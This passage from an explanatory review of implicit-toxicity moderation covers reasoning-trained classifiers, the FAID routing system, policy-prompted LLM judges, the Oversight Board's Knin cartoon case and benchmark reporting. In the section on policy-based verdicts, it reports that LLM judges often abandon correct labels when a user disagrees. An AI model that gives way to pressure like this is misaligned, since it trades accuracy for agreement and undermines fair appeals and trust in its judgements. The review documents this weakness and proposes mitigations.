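| Trained on the reasoning | 62% | 27% |
| With toxic examples repeated | 82% | 72% |
| With changing weights | 86% | 85% |
| With practice on better and worse answers | 87% | 85% |

Training at first made the model worse because only 4 percent of the comments were toxic, so it learned to classify nearly all of them as harmless. Repeating the toxic examples fixed this.

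The final score is ten points above the untrained model's, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning, because the comparison doesn't include a version of Qwen trained on verdicts alone. CamemBERT, an older French classifier, reached 81 percent after training on the same comments without writing out any reasoning. The benefit of reasoning may therefore be closer to five points than ten, and some of that could come from Qwen being a better model.

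Step-by-step reasoning also can't reveal a coded meaning the model doesn't know. On some French forums, users use "Suédois" (Swedes) to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini read a comment about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison.

Such errors can get into the benchmark. Delaval and colleagues automatically labelled a comment non-toxic if GPT-4o-mini considered it harmless or gave it a low score, a rule that labelled about 90 percent of the dataset. They checked the rule on a sample of 500 comments and found almost perfect agreement with a human annotator. But an annotator who did not know the coded language would make the same mistake as the model.

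### Sorting posts by what a reader needs to know

Step-by-step reasoning takes time, and many posts don't need it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, by Wang and colleagues, divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent comments and presents FAID, a system that treats each category differently. A small classifier first sorts the comments. Shallow ones go to another quick classifier. For targeted ones, a large language model explains whom or what the comment refers to, and a trained model judges the comment together with the explanation. For context-dependent ones, a language model guesses the missing background using written rules it has revised by trial and error.

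The table compares FAID with the best of eleven other methods on each dataset. The second column shows the results when people, instead of the classifier, sorted the comments.

| Dataset | FAID accuracy | Accuracy with human sorting | FAID F1 | Best rival's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 82.3% | 82.9% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Latent Hatred (English) | 69.6% | 70.1% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 74.7% | 77.8% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
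| ProsCons (Chinese) | 91.3% | 91.2% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

FAID had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but other methods had higher F1 scores on two. Having people sort the comments hardly helped, so most of FAID's errors must come from judging comments rather than from sending them to the wrong method. Some of its success on SBIC may also be superficial, because in this dataset, which Wiegand and colleagues call SBFrames, the mention of a minority or the form of a joke often predicts the label. FAID also adapts to the test comments, though not to their labels, before making its final classifications of targeted ones, so it might do less well on posts that arrive one at a time.

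FAID's main advantage is speed. It took 1.8 seconds per comment on SBIC, compared with 6.4 seconds for a rival system that has language models debate each difficult comment, though a simple classifier took 0.05 seconds or less. FAID's quick method for shallow comments saves time but loses some accuracy. The slower rule-based method did better on those comments in three of the four datasets, including SBIC, where it scored 89 percent against 82 percent.

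FAID still makes the usual mistakes of flagging harmless profanity and missing implicit toxicity. It flagged a Chinese comment that used a swear word to praise a player's skill, and it missed a remark that a woman promoted so quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses". It also classed "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as harmless, although the reference label is hateful. That sentence could be about a concentration camp or a summer camp. A system that generates the missing context may get it wrong, so it is better to provide the real conversation when it is available, as ToxiREX does.

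Annotators agreed fairly well on the three categories, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.70, though they were experienced moderators and the question was simpler than those in ToxiREX. A benchmark maker on a limited budget may do better to label what a reader needs to know than to describe in full what each post implies.

### Models that apply a written policy

A large language model can cover implicit toxicity without new training data if it can follow a policy that mentions such toxicity. Delaval and colleagues wrote such a policy for their French benchmark. It lists insults, threats, dehumanisation and demeaning stereotypes, including ironic ones. Under the policy, content can be toxic "even without explicit insults or vulgarity" if it implies a hostile judgement, and vulgar messages may be harmless.

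The policy made almost no difference to accuracy. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 76.5 percent with a short definition of toxicity and 77.2 percent with the detailed policy. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 was 83.6 percent accurate with both. It caught 98 percent of the toxic comments with the short definition, but it wrongly flagged about 31 percent of the harmless comments under either version, so the policy's warning about vulgarity evidently did not help much.

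One reason may be that the policy is vague where it matters most. Its list of toxic content ends with "highly problematic positions", which could cover almost any opinion a reader dislikes. The annotators had the same difficulty, and one wondered whether a view on immigration was toxic or just one they disagreed with. Making the policy longer does not settle such cases unless its author decides which of them count as toxic.

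Examples can help, but they don't do so reliably. A single example raised Qwen's accuracy to 81 percent. But in *SMARTER*, sixteen examples often made commercial models worse, and GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on one hate speech dataset fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

Training a model to explain its labels may help it distinguish implicit hate from explicit hate and harmless text. Researchers gave a small Llama model the definition of each label and 256 examples per label, and had it write explanations for both the right label and the wrong ones. They then trained it to prefer the right explanation. On the Latent Hatred dataset, it reached an average F1 of 0.69 for distinguishing explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless tweets. The same base model scored 0.62 when trained on the whole dataset without explanations. The first model had also been trained on a separate collection of explained hate speech,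 so the explanations for Latent Hatred may not account for all of the improvement.

A policy-based verdict can also be fragile. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models as judges of toxicity, safety and other qualities. The models seldom changed their verdicts when researchers repeated the question, but often did when somebody disagreed, and most of these changes were away from the correct label. The researchers had chosen uncertain items, so the models would probably be steadier on ordinary posts, but implicit toxicity is often uncertain too.

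Most moderation systems don't discuss their verdicts, so this weakness matters mainly for appeals and for systems where several models debate a post. A platform could have a fresh model or a person decide the appeal instead of letting the user argue with the original model. The study also found that disagreement among models was the best easily measured sign of an unstable verdict, so posts that divide the models are good candidates for human review.

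### The Knin cartoon

People applying a written policy can also miss implicit toxicity, even when they all agree. In its *Knin cartoon* decision of June 2022, the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, considered a video that about 40 human reviews had cleared.

A Croatian Facebook page posted the video in December 2021. It was an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" in which rats overrun the city of Knin, and a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads them into a tractor. The narrator says that the rats disappeared forever and everyone lived happily ever after.

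The video never mentions Serbs, but a viewer who knew the history behind its references could hardly miss the meaning. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war in Croatia. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in an operation that drove out many Serb civilians, some of them on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb war song. The rats also sing about a Serbian resistance leader from the Second World War.

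Meta's hate speech policy at the time banned comparisons between an ethnic group and animals that people regard as inferior, and its internal guidance listed vermin among them. The video had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. All the reviewers spoke Croatian, but none found a violation or passed the case to a specialist team. After enough reviews had cleared the video, an automated system began rejecting further reports.

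Meta changed its position twice after the Board took up the case. It first removed the video, deciding that it violated the spirit of the policy but not the letter. It later concluded that the video had violated the letter too, and explained that it had previously assumed the policy did not cover groups identified only by implication.

Meta's policy was not limited to explicit comparisons, and the Board ruled that it covered implicit references too, but the policy didn't say so clearly. The Board inferred from the reviews that moderators had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. This is the most likely explanation for their decisions, though the Board does not report asking them. Meta also told moderators to apply the letter of the policy without considering intent, which made a narrow reading more likely.

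The Board recommended that Meta state that the policy prohibits implicit references to protected groups when people would reasonably understand the reference. That standard would cover the cartoon without requiring moderators to search every post for hidden meanings. It does not specify whose understanding counts, which matters for a dog whistle that only insiders recognise.

The case also shows that annotators can all agree on a wrong label. If those 40 reviews had been votes on a benchmark label, the cartoon would have entered the dataset as harmless with perfect agreement. Annotators may agree because they all understand a text correctly, or because a badly worded guideline has led them all to the same mistake.

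Even a clear rule has less effect if the platform acts only on near-certain cases. Meta's 2025 decision to require much higher confidence before removing posts probably affects implicit hostility more than slurs, because systems and reviewers are less sure when judging it.

### Responses short of removal

Removing a post is a severe response to a doubtful inference about its meaning, so platforms might prefer milder ones. They could label the post, show it to fewer people, send it to a reviewer, leave it for other users to answer, or ask the writer to rephrase it.

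Choosing how to respond is easier if a system scores wording and message separately for toxicity. Someone who swears at a printer may need only a suggestion to rephrase, and text detoxification is well suited to that. Rewriting can't fix a polite proposal to expel a group, so a high score for the message should lead to human review.

ToxiREX is a small test of this separation, because its annotators had to say whether a comment was toxic only because of its wording. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.41, ranging from 0.20 in Arabic to 0.57 in Dutch. GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for guessing in proportion to how common each answer was. People and models can make the distinction to some extent, but not yet well enough for a platform to use it to choose automatic penalties.

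The Oversight Board considered and rejected labels, warning screens and reduced distribution for the Knin cartoon, arguing that they would not adequately protect people from the cumulative effect of such content. It gave no measurements to support this, and its reasoning depends partly on the severity of the video, which celebrated the expulsion of an ethnic group. The same conclusion might not hold for a mild stereotype or an ambiguous joke.

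Tonneau and colleagues estimate that human reviewers could prevent 80 percent of exposure to English-language hate, but this depends on reviewers recognising hate when they see it. Adding reviewers helps little if they all apply the same narrow rule. In the Knin case, reviewers saw the video repeatedly and cleared it each time. Meta's specialist teams could have considered intent and context, but no reviewer sent the video to them, which the Board called "a systemic breakdown".

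Counterspeech answers a hostile post with an argument instead of removing it. A platform that wants to encourage counterspeech must at least avoid flagging it, which is hard to automate. In ToxiREX, annotators had a kappa of only 0.19 on whether a comment was a reasoned reply with another perspective. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.88, but guessing would have given 0.85 because such replies were rare. Counterspeech can also become hostile itself. In the thread about Ukrainians in Poland, a user defends the protesters in several replies, then suggests that the other user is "just homophobic", and the annotators classed that comment as having a toxic implication. A platform would also need to know whether counterspeech changes anyone's behaviour, which these results don't measure.

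### Stating what a score covers

A benchmark maker who can't use any of these methods can still describe accurately what the benchmark tests. Neither "toxicity" nor "explicit toxicity" is enough of a description, since TextDetox uses the second term for a scope that excludes much openly hateful speech. Schouten and colleagues warn against definitions that rely on undefined terms, such as a definition of hate speech that mentions "hateful expressions". A useful description would give at least the following information.

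| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What makes a text toxic | Offensive wording, a hostile message, or either |
| How researchers found the texts | A search for obscenities, or a random sample |
| What they discarded and why | TextDetox kept 600 of 3,488 Japanese sentences, mostly because the rest had nothing acceptable to preserve |
| What annotators could see | Single comments of 5 to 25 words in ToxiFrench, chains of 4 to 10 comments in ToxiREX |
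| Results for each kind of text | FAID's accuracy on Latent Hatred was 64% for shallow comments, 81% for targeted ones and 68% for context-dependent ones |

The last row shows why a single average can mislead. FAID's overall accuracy on Latent Hatred was 70 percent, but it did worst on the comments whose meaning was easiest to see, where a reader would expect it to do best.

For TextDetox, an accurate description might be: "This benchmark measures how well systems rewrite rude sentences whose main message is acceptable. It does not test whether they can detect sarcasm, coded hostility or openly hateful proposals." The organisers already publish most of this information on their task page, but readers can easily leave it out when they summarise the rule, as Dang and D'Elia did. The description should also appear next to the scores on the leaderboard, because someone who sees only the leaderboard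 is even less likely to know what the scores leave out.
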